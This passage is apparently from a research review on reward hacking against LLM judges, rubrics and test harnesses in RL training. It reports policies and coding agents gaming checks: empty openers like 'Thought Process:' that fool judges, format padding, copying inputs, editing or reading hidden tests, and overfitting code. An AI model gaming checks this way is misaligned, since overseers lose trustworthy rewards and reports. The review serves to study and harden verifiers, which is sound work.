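With equal weights, the policy learned to return images almost identical to the originals. Picture quality rose because the originals were good pictures. All three rewards used the same judge, so the collapse came from the formula. The judge could be right that nothing had changed, so the premise that failed is premise 4 (an output that passes the check does the task).

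Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *ProductConsistency*, found the same exploit in advertising images, where a model must place a product in a new scene without altering its shape or label. One reward measured how similar the product looked before and after the edit. The policy reproduced the input instead of editing it, which lowered GPT-5.1's rating of aesthetics from 8.25 for the original model to 5.39 for the trained one, even as its rating of product consistency rose from 8.46 to 9.09.

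A reward based on captions worked better. A vision-language model described the product in the edited image, and the reward measured how closely that description matched the text used to generate the product image. Consistency rose to 8.89 and aesthetics to 8.34. An unchanged image should also score well on this reward, so the policy could still exploit it by copying. Perhaps the captions ignored small visual differences, so a successful edit could score nearly as high as a copy and copying offered little advantage.

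Judges also vary widely in how well they detect unwanted changes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreserveReward*, tested them on pairs of edits that people had rated for preservation. On one benchmark, GPT-6.1-Sol agreed with the human ratings on 82.7% of pairs, Zhao and colleagues' judge on 53.7%, and an untrained 9-billion-parameter model on 39.8%. Training the 9-billion-parameter model on reference scores raised its agreement to 67.3%. Further training, guided by versions of the model that were given matching close-ups of both images, raised it to 80.6%. A 27-billion-parameter version reached 84.7%.

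The researchers then used these preservation scores as the reward for an image editor and reported fewer unwanted changes on three benchmarks. However, those results measure only preservation, and an unchanged image would also score well. The paper includes examples of successful edits but no overall score for following instructions, so the benchmark results don't show whether the editor also made fewer of the requested changes.

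Judges of image edits also respond to things that have nothing to do with the edit. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, showed five judges the original image, the instruction and the edited image, then added irrelevant cues. A made-up claim that most evaluators liked the edit raised every judge's ratings for following the instruction, editing quality and preserving detail. Adding a small sticker to the edited image changed scores more than altering the brightness or color of the whole picture. A judge might reasonably treat a sticker as an unwanted change, so the effect of the made-up claim is clearer evidence of bias.

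When the judges compared two edits of the same image, swapping the order of the edits reversed up to 60.9% of the verdicts. Repeating the question without a swap reversed between 1.0% and 10.5%.

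## Reference answers, specifications and rubrics

A judge that has the correct answer only has to decide whether the policy's answer matches it, without interpreting a document or an image. This makes a reference answer an easy test of premise 3, that the judge uses the material, even though a reference answer is not itself source material. A judge that can't use a one-line answer properly will probably not do better with a long article.

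### Expert answers to finance questions

*No Free Labels* measures how much a correct reference answer helps a judge. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models also judged the same responses.

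The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when it marked one response at a time. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two columns cover different questions, so comparisons are safest within a column.

| What GPT-4o received | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
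| No reference answer | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without an expert's answer, GPT-4o judged little better than chance on questions it couldn't answer itself. Using its own answer as the reference didn't help on those questions, for the same reason that committing to an answer first backfired on Gozel's duration-parsing task. With expert answers, even the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B could judge better than GPT-4o without them.

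The reference has to be right, though. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall agreement with the experts was 0.69 with expert answers and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers edited the expert answers to make them slightly wrong. With an answer to an unrelated question, agreement was 0.50, no worse than with no reference. Judges sometimes overruled the wrong references, as Lee and colleagues also found.

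GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that came with the existing benchmark, and 15 of the 40 were incorrect or had faulty reasoning. But people don't have to write every reference themselves, since answers that GPT-4o wrote and humans verified gave an agreement of 0.61, not far below the experts' own.

All the responses in this study were real attempts at the questions, but a policy in training may stop making real attempts if something else earns the same reward.

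### Responses with no answer in them

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed when the policy learned to write openers with no answer after them. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received each question, the reference answer and the policy's response. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of the responses as correct.

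The researchers then tried ten such strings, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages, on a range of judges. None of the strings contains an answer, so a judge that accepts one has made a mistake. The table shows average false-positive rates for the ten strings on two sets of math problems and one set of general questions.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | General questions |
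|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 22.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 17.5% | 10.4% |
| o1 | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 25.6% | 0.7% |

These exploits are input-independent, since the same string works on thousands of questions. The general-purpose judges were given the correct answer and instructed to reject unclear or incomplete solutions, but several still accepted the strings most of the time. Blocking known strings wouldn't solve the problem. The researchers searched a large collection of text for similar sentences and found "Let's do this step by step", which GPT-4o accepted on half of the GSM8K questions.

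Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts had mixed effects. For Qwen2.5-72B, the false-positive rate on the general questions fell from 51.4% to 5.3%, but on GSM8K it rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

### Leaving out the question

The larger Qwen judges were easier to fool than the mid-sized ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference with its own solution instead of with the policy's response. They occasionally saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this. An empty response could then pass because the judge's own answer matched the reference.

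A test of this idea removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. The table shows the average false-positive rates.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME (competition math) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
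| General questions | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

On GSM8K, the larger judge accepted 87.6% of the empty responses when it was given the question and none when it wasn't. The question seems to have interfered with a comparison the judge could otherwise make well. More input can therefore make a judge easier to game, even when the input is accurate and relevant. This is a serious problem for the simplest argument for source material, which is that a judge with more to check against should be harder to fool.

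The exception is NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions from many fields, where the larger judge still accepted half of the empty responses. The judge had no question to solve, so the researchers' explanation can't account for those errors.

However, a judge may need the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, so Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving it out of the prompt only for math. They measured how often judges accepted empty responses, not how many correct answers the shorter prompt would cause judges to reject.

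Their other remedy was to retrain the judge. They started with 160,000 graded responses from earlier research and added 20,000 solutions cut off after the first sentence, all labeled as wrong. The resulting 7B judge accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model, and agreed better with human graders. However, an earlier judge trained on the original 160,000 responses alone already averaged 1.1%. The extra examples mattered more in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The researchers didn't report training a policy against the new judge, so it may have weaknesses that tests with fixed strings can't reveal.

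The newest of these judges, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, and current models may reject all ten strings. But a policy isn't limited to those ten. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, describes a search for damaging tokens among those a judge itself was likely to produce. The tokens it found pushed false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, which the review calls an upper bound. More realistic additions to a response produced false-positive rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges built from Llama models, and at most 23% on those built from Qwen and Gemma models.

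### Better test accuracy, worse training

A simple program can also compare an answer with the key, and it won't accept an empty opener as correct. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that such programs almost never accept a wrong answer to a math problem but reject about 14% of correct ones. One program rejected 45° because the key gave the angle as π/4. The programs rejected more correct answers when the policy was stronger.

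The researchers therefore had a language model review the answers the program rejected. They tried a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no special training, then a version they fine-tuned as a judge. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers the judge accepts. Both cover only answers the program rejected. The last column is the trained policy's best average score on six math benchmarks.

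| Second judge | Precision | Recall | Policy's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| 1.5B model, no special training | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on both measures but worse to train against. After about 450 steps, the rewards it gave surged while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single opening bracket or a long string of gibberish. When the researchers repeated the experiment with science questions, the policy scored 35.9% on a separate test, slightly below its 36.4% before training. When trained with the program alone, it scored 41.4%.

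A more accurate judge isn't always easier to hack. General-Verifier, a judge from another group, was more accurate than either model in the table, and training with it raised the science score to 45.0%. The policy apparently never learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, although Huang and colleagues fooled the judge 22% of the time by adding a misleading preamble to wrong answers, and Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8% of MATH problems.

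Similarly, the 1.5B model without special training accepted meaningless symbols as answers 23.6% of the time, but the policy trained against it didn't exploit this. Huang and colleagues think their policies may have been too weak to find the exploit, in which case a stronger policy could hack the same judge. Their usual prompt for judges without special training also left out the question. If they used that prompt in these attacks, removing the question is not enough to protect a small judge.

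The most robust judges in the study gave verdicts without writing out any reasoning. Two versions of one such judge, xVerify, accepted at most 1.1% of wrong answers under the main types of attack. When the researchers trained a policy with the larger version, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those GPT-4o gave. They argue that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. That is plausible, but xVerify was also trained on different data from the judge that failed, and the larger version had twice as many parameters. On open-ended requests, policies have hacked both judges that write out their reasoning and judges that don't.

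### Headings and bullet points

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports that formatting can mislead a judge that has the correct answer. Su trained Qwen3-4B on factual questions. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each response with the correct answer, using the long grading prompt from the SimpleQA benchmark.

After about 400 training steps, the policy's score on SimpleQA suddenly rose from about 5% to about 95%, although SimpleQA wasn't in the training data. Su then examined a fixed sample of 150 questions, where the increase was smaller but still large.

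| Policy | Judge accepts | Response contains the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| After training | 31.3% | 6.7% |

The second measure is rough, since it looks only for the correct answer or its main words, but it gives no sign that the policy had learned more facts. The policy's responses had become longer and full of headings, bold text and bullet points, and often included an invented "key context" section. The judge graded the same responses five times with almost the same result, so its mistake was consistent.

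To test whether formatting was the cause, Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to the untrained model's responses without changing the answers. The judge then accepted 17.3% of them, up from 5.3%. But the acceptance rate for the trained policy's responses, which were already heavily formatted, rose almost as much, from 31.3% to 41.3%. GPT-4o may have corrected some answers while rewriting them, and Su doesn't report checking for this. When a different model did the reformatting, the trained policy's acceptance rate barely changed and the untrained model's rose to 20.0%, which fits the formatting explanation better.

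Su then switched to a five-line prompt that asks only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and hasn't seen the problem since. This is encouraging, but only one of the 16 original runs went wrong, and the new judge also used different sampling settings. Both prompts included the correct answer, so giving the judge that answer wasn't enough by itself to prevent hacking.

### Checking against written requirements

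Checking an output against a specification leaves more room for error than comparing two answers, because the judge has to work out whether the output meets each requirement.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests this on a task where the policy translates a programming problem from English into a formal specification that a computer can check. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the specifications and then judged them, with access to the English problem and a few test cases. Automated tests had found mistakes in 191 of the 527 specifications. Although this judge is much newer than those that accepted empty openers, it still accepted 49 of the 191, a false-positive rate of 26%. It also rejected 8% of the specifications that passed the tests.

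*claimcheck* (2026) attributes such errors to expectations set by the original request. A model that has just read a request to sort a list tends to agree that the formal specification describes sorting, even if the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program could satisfy that specification by always returning an empty list, because the output need not contain the same items as the input.

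The proposed remedy uses two models. The first describes the formal specification in plain English without seeing the original request, so it can't fill in what the request leads it to expect. The second compares that description with the request. Zhou's stricter remedy for math similarly hid the policy's answer until the judge had finished its own.

Judges can also be too strict with written requirements. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) found that language models often rejected correct programs, claiming that the programs didn't meet the requirements or might contain defects. A policy trained on such verdicts would lose reward for correct work.

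### Two ways to hack a rubric

Medical advice and explanations of science rarely have a single correct answer, so developers often write a rubric for each request. A rubric is a list of criteria with weights, and the judge decides which ones a response meets. If all the criteria describe desirable features, the score is:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The policy can raise this score without giving a better response if the judge gives credit for a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science requests, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They then checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4,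 Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they hadn't used in training.

To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers compared the policy's responses every 25 training steps to find criteria for which it had just started to receive credit. They counted the credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of this credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65% for medical requests and from 63% to 75% for science requests. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science.

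The stronger judge also led to better medical answers. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316 and didn't decline much from its peak.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited statements that the response had only implied, or accepted a statement on the right topic that didn't make the specific point required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions.

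A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. A panel of three models compared the untrained model's medical answers with those of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of requests when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

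| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should include, such as facts, disclaimers and clear formatting, and only 8.6% to errors and other things it should avoid. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose. Responses that met more of the criteria for what to include tended to be longer, but this correlation doesn't prove that the rubrics caused the decline in quality.

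The panel's instructions may have exaggerated the decline. Under them, the models were supposed to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which is close to how the two policies differed. No human raters compared the answers. On HealthBench requests, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the researchers' own medical requests.

These rubrics are also closer to partial answer keys than to general sets of requirements, because nearly half of their weight goes to specific statements that the response should make. Showing the untrained model the medical criteria raised its panel score from 0.25 to 0.75, higher than any policy reached without seeing them.

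### A worse answer with a perfect score

Suppose a pregnant patient asks why a blood test found slightly low hemoglobin. The rubric below is made up, but its criteria resemble some of those Mahmoud and colleagues list.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that plasma increases more than red blood cells in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood | 5 | Met | Met |
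| Lists at least three symptoms of anemia | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Advises the patient to speak to a doctor or midwife | 2 | Met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Met | Met |
| **Score** | **11** | **0.73** | **1.00** |

The short answer is accurate but names only two symptoms. The long answer names six but adds the false claim that low hemoglobin in pregnancy never needs treatment, which could lead the patient to ignore a real deficiency. A judge that applies every criterion correctly still gives the long answer a perfect score. The rubric makes premise 4 (an output that passes the check does the task) false here.

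Adding a criterion for medical accuracy helps only if it has enough weight. If its weight is w, the short answer scores (8 + w)/(11 + w) and the long one scores 11/(11 + w). The short answer wins only when w is greater than 3, the weight of the criterion it missed, so the accuracy criterion would need more than 21% of the rubric's total weight. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, criteria that required the judge to check correctness had 3.6% of the weight.

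The judge would also have to recognize the false statement. The rubric doesn't cover treatment, so the judge must rely on its own medical knowledge or on a source such as a clinical guideline. A rubric can therefore set out what the answer should cover, while source material helps the judge check the answer's other claims.

### Changing the rubric during training

Many rubrics share general criteria such as "well-organized". A policy that learns to open every response with a bulleted summary can meet that criterion on thousands of requests. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) tried to reduce the reward for such habits by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all responses to the same request on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

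The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results. Without dropout, the training judge's score for an 8B policy on difficult HealthBench requests rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. The next table gives the stronger judge's scores with no dropout and with about half of the criteria dropped. The late scores are averages over the last third of training.

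| Requests | Dropout | Peak score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. For science requests, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a policy 10 points better than the late average with dropout. Finding that peak requires a trustworthy second judge, because the training judge's score kept rising.

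Random dropout also can't add a missing criterion, so it wouldn't remove the false statement about hemoglobin. Other methods change the criteria themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the policy's errors. MetaRubric also gives separate credit for covering the required content and for supporting it with evidence, so a policy can't earn full marks just by mentioning the right topics.

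## Test cases and executed checks

A judge can have a program's test cases in its prompt and never run them. A test harness runs the program on each test input and compares the result with the expected output. The harness's verdict depends on what the program does, so a confident comment or neat formatting can't change it. Premise 3, that the judge uses the material, holds here because the harness applies every test. But a wrong program may still pass all the tests (premise 4), and the policy may be able to recognize or alter them (premise 5).

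Reading a test can lead to a very different verdict than running it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write new tests to reject programs known to be wrong. A judge then read each test and decided whether it would work. Running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of the judge's approvals, and 30 of those were wrong. In one run, the judge's verdicts implied that the new tests had fixed 7 of 8 weak test suites, but execution confirmed only one.

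### How wrong programs pass

Suppose each test has a probability d of exposing a given wrong program, and the tests are independent. The program then passes all k tests with probability:

(1 − d)^k

If d is 0.1, the program passes 10 tests 35% of the time and 50 tests only 0.5% of the time. Adding tests helps less when they have the same gaps, as they often do. In Gozel's range-merging task, no visible test covered the mistake that most of the winning programs made. For a mistake like that, d is 0 and more tests of the same kind don't help.

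In the next table, 99% of a policy's wrong programs contain ordinary mistakes with d = 0.1, and the other 1% contain a mistake that no test covers.

| Number of tests | Ordinary mistakes that pass | Untested mistakes that pass | All wrong programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 100% | 35.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 100% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 100% | 1.0% |

With 50 tests, about two thirds of the wrong programs that earn a reward already contain the untested mistake, even though it appears in only 1% of all wrong programs. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so the mistake can become more common. If it spreads to 30% of wrong programs, the harness accepts about 30% of wrong programs, and doubling the number of tests hardly changes that. The tests no longer act as independent chances to catch an error, because the policy has moved toward errors that all of them miss.

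### Wrong programs on current benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, each with the developers' fix. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, also ran the projects' other tests, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed. They then generated tests to compare passing patches with the developers' fixes and found that 29.6% behaved differently. A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong. When they inspected 77 of these patches by hand, they were certain that 28.6% were incorrect.

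*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 passing programs written by newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. An AI agent read each program and its task, then wrote tests for requirements it suspected the program had missed. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the behavior being tested.

| Benchmark | Passing programs | Share that violated the task | Success rate before and after the audit |
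|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% / 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% / 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% / 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% / 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% / 16.5% |

Overall, 34.4% of the passing programs violated their task. Most of these programs came from DeepSWE, and without it the rate is 18.6%. DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon had the highest violation rates, although their tests were written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks.

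Rajan's estimate for DeepSWE is far lower. Of 1,344 passing patches by five leading models, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. But 542 of the 1,344, about 40%, gave a different answer from the reference solution on something the instructions specified. That is close to Yao and colleagues' 43.5%, so the two studies may disagree mainly about which deviations are errors, rather than how often programs deviate. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if three model verdicts went against it, and calls the result a lower bound. The studies also used different models and patches, and both relied on language models to decide what counted as wrong, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two estimates.

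Wrong programs also get into training data. Rajan examined 873 solutions from a public dataset that had been used to train a coding model. All of them passed their tasks' tests, but 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on a case that the issue described. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, compared with 5.4% and 2.3% for two other public datasets.

### Does optimization find the gaps?

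*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on whether training makes models exploit gaps in tests. The experiment trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short programming tasks. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from roughly a hundred generated tests per task.

The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the undeserved rewards went to verifiably wrong code. But the share of undeserved rewards started at its long-run level and didn't grow over 400 training steps. On held-out tasks, the model trained on the weaker tests finished only 0.20 points behind the one trained on the stronger tests. The wrong programs resembled ones the model had written before training, so Zhang thinks the tests were rewarding existing mistakes rather than causing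 new ones. The share didn't grow in two other small models either.

This result counts against the idea that a policy quickly learns what the tests miss, at least for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short tasks. A stronger model may find more of what they miss. For 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan asked two Claude models to write patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Both could see part of the developers' fix, which a policy in training wouldn't have. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%.

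Repeated revision can also fit code to its tests. Most bug reports don't include tests, so some coding systems generate their own and revise the code until it passes. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) found that, of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patches that passed the generated tests, 21.8% failed the developers' tests. When the model revised the patches that had failed the generated tests, another 22 passed them, but 14 of those failed the developers' tests. This failure rate may be higher simply because the issues were harder, since the model's first attempts at them had failed. When the researchers hid the generated tests and told the model only whether it had passed, 13 of 18 newly passing patches still failed the developers' tests.

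The problem appears to be worse for large programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would require both in one query. Every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 points for projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

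Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but ordinary bugs can also make a program pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones. Better evidence of reward hacking is that the gap didn't close when agents got more attempts, and in several settings it widened.

### When agents exploit the tests

A coding agent can run commands and edit files, so it may be able to change the tests or write code that handles only the tested cases. The survey by Wang and colleagues separates tampering with tests from exploiting a judge's blind spots, because tampering changes the check itself.

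*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured both kinds of shortcut by making the tests contradict the task. For example, the task might require a function to return 4 while the altered test checks for 5. The instructions tell the agent to follow the task and to stop if the tests are wrong, so any pass reveals a shortcut. When one expected result was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench but only 2.9% of a set of shorter programming problems. When the SWE-bench tests contradicted each other as well as the task, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

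When tests were contradictory, GPT-5 took shortcuts on 92% of the shorter problems under a loose prompt but only 1% under the strictest one. On the SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving agents an explicit way to report a faulty task and stop worked better there, cutting the rate to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, though it had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

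Contradictory tests leave an agent no honest way to pass, so these rates may be a poor guide to how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on two existing benchmarks. The models took shortcuts on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks they tried, but on at most 2% of the problems in EvilGenie, where most have an honest solution.

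In Roth and colleagues' own benchmark, each of 89 otherwise ordinary tasks has an added folder containing the reference solution and the tests. Monitoring software records any access to these files, so no judge has to decide whether the agent opened them. The next table gives the share of tasks on which each of two of the models did so.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
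| No warning | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read this folder | 0.0% | 16.3% |

A note in the folder describes the folder's contents but doesn't forbid reading them, so the first row may include some agents that saw nothing wrong with looking. The second row is the most realistic, since developers can tell an agent not to cheat but can't name a weakness they haven't noticed.

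*BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) planted shortcuts in the data instead. Agents built prediction models and tried to raise their scores on a public test set. They couldn't edit the evaluator. In two of the three tasks, the training data leaked information about the public test cases that wouldn't be available for new cases. In the third, the labels were random, so there was nothing to learn. Two model judges, which also saw scores on a hidden test set, classified an average of 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%.

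Some of these runs may have been ordinary modeling, because half of the prompts asked only for a high public score, and using every pattern in the training data is normal practice. But warning the agents against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose. Locking the evaluator couldn't have prevented the shortcuts, because the agents didn't need to touch it. BaitBench is therefore more relevant to premise 4 than to premise 5.

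### Protecting the tests

Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful shortcuts to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, valid tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that decline. It helped most with models like Opus 4.1, which had mainly changed the tests, but it couldn't stop agents from writing code that worked only for the tested cases.

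Another option is to grade the work in a separate environment that the agent can't reach. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried this on 102 terminal tasks in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They then had a weaker model repeatedly search for remaining exploits and repair the checks, keeping a repair only if known honest solutions still passed. The table shows success rates for Claude Opus 5. For the last two columns, the researchers explicitly told it to look for exploits.

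| Grading | Honest attempts | Attacks | Attacks with access to the checking code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Separate environment and repaired checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Isolation more than halved successful attacks without making honest work harder. But it made almost no difference when Opus 5 could read the checking code, because the checks still had gaps. Fixing those gaps helped, though 63.1% of the attacks made with access to the code still succeeded.

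### Held-out tests and model judges

Held-out tests can catch code that works only on the visible tests, but they miss mistakes that neither set covers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) held out about 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Three of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions passed both sets without solving the problem in general. The two sets came from the same source and had the same gaps. SpecBench's hidden tests avoid some of these shared gaps by checking combinations of features instead of more examples of the same kind.

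Gabor and colleagues also had language models compare each solution with the problem statement. On the clearly stated problems, GPT-5 caught every known case of reward hacking or overly narrow code, with one false alarm. There were only 12 known cases across all the problems, and the researchers didn't check every solution the judge approved.

The same approach was less reliable on larger codebases. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for shortcuts in transcripts of agents passing impossible tests. The models caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the judge had the task specification but still accepted an agent's plausible excuse for code that contradicted it.

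TestJack combines the two approaches. A model reads the specification and the program to decide what to test, and running the tests shows whether the program fails. On three benchmarks, Yao and colleagues compared tests written before the audit agent saw any submissions with tests written after. The tests written beforehand caught 13.4% of the programs that the full audit had rejected. The researchers also audited up to three sampled submissions per task and ran the resulting tests on the others, and this raised the share caught to 72.4%. A separate method that strengthens tests in advance caught 9.9%. The comparison used the full audit's verdicts as the standard, which favors tests produced in the same way.

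The cheaper version was also much stricter, and about half of the programs it rejected had passed the full audit. Yao and colleagues mainly blame vague task descriptions, which didn't make clear whether programs needed the behavior the new tests checked for. If used as a reward, such tests could penalize correct programs for differing from the reference solution.

Both versions also need a reference solution to check the new tests, and new programming tasks often don't have one. Skipping that check would be risky. When Rajan ran the model-written repair tests on the developers' own fixes, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct code. Cost is another obstacle to using the full audit in training, since the reported figures imply about $9 per program.

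## How to test whether a judge has become harder to game

Training changes the summaries a judge has to score, so measuring its agreement with human labels on a fixed set of summaries is useful but doesn't show whether adding the source article to its prompt made it harder to game. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) likewise points out that a judge scores only the current policy's outputs during training, so its accuracy on other outputs can be misleading. The subtitle judge that chose the better translation 99.5% of the time still failed once a policy trained against it.

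Average accuracy can hide errors on the outputs that training will favor, as *CriticHack* (2026) reports for a visual reward model in robotics. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policies trained on it. Accuracy can still identify a clearly weaker judge. Before policy training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 82.9% of medical rubric criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. The policies later exploited GPT-4o-mini far more than GPT-OSS-120B.

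### Equal optimization pressure

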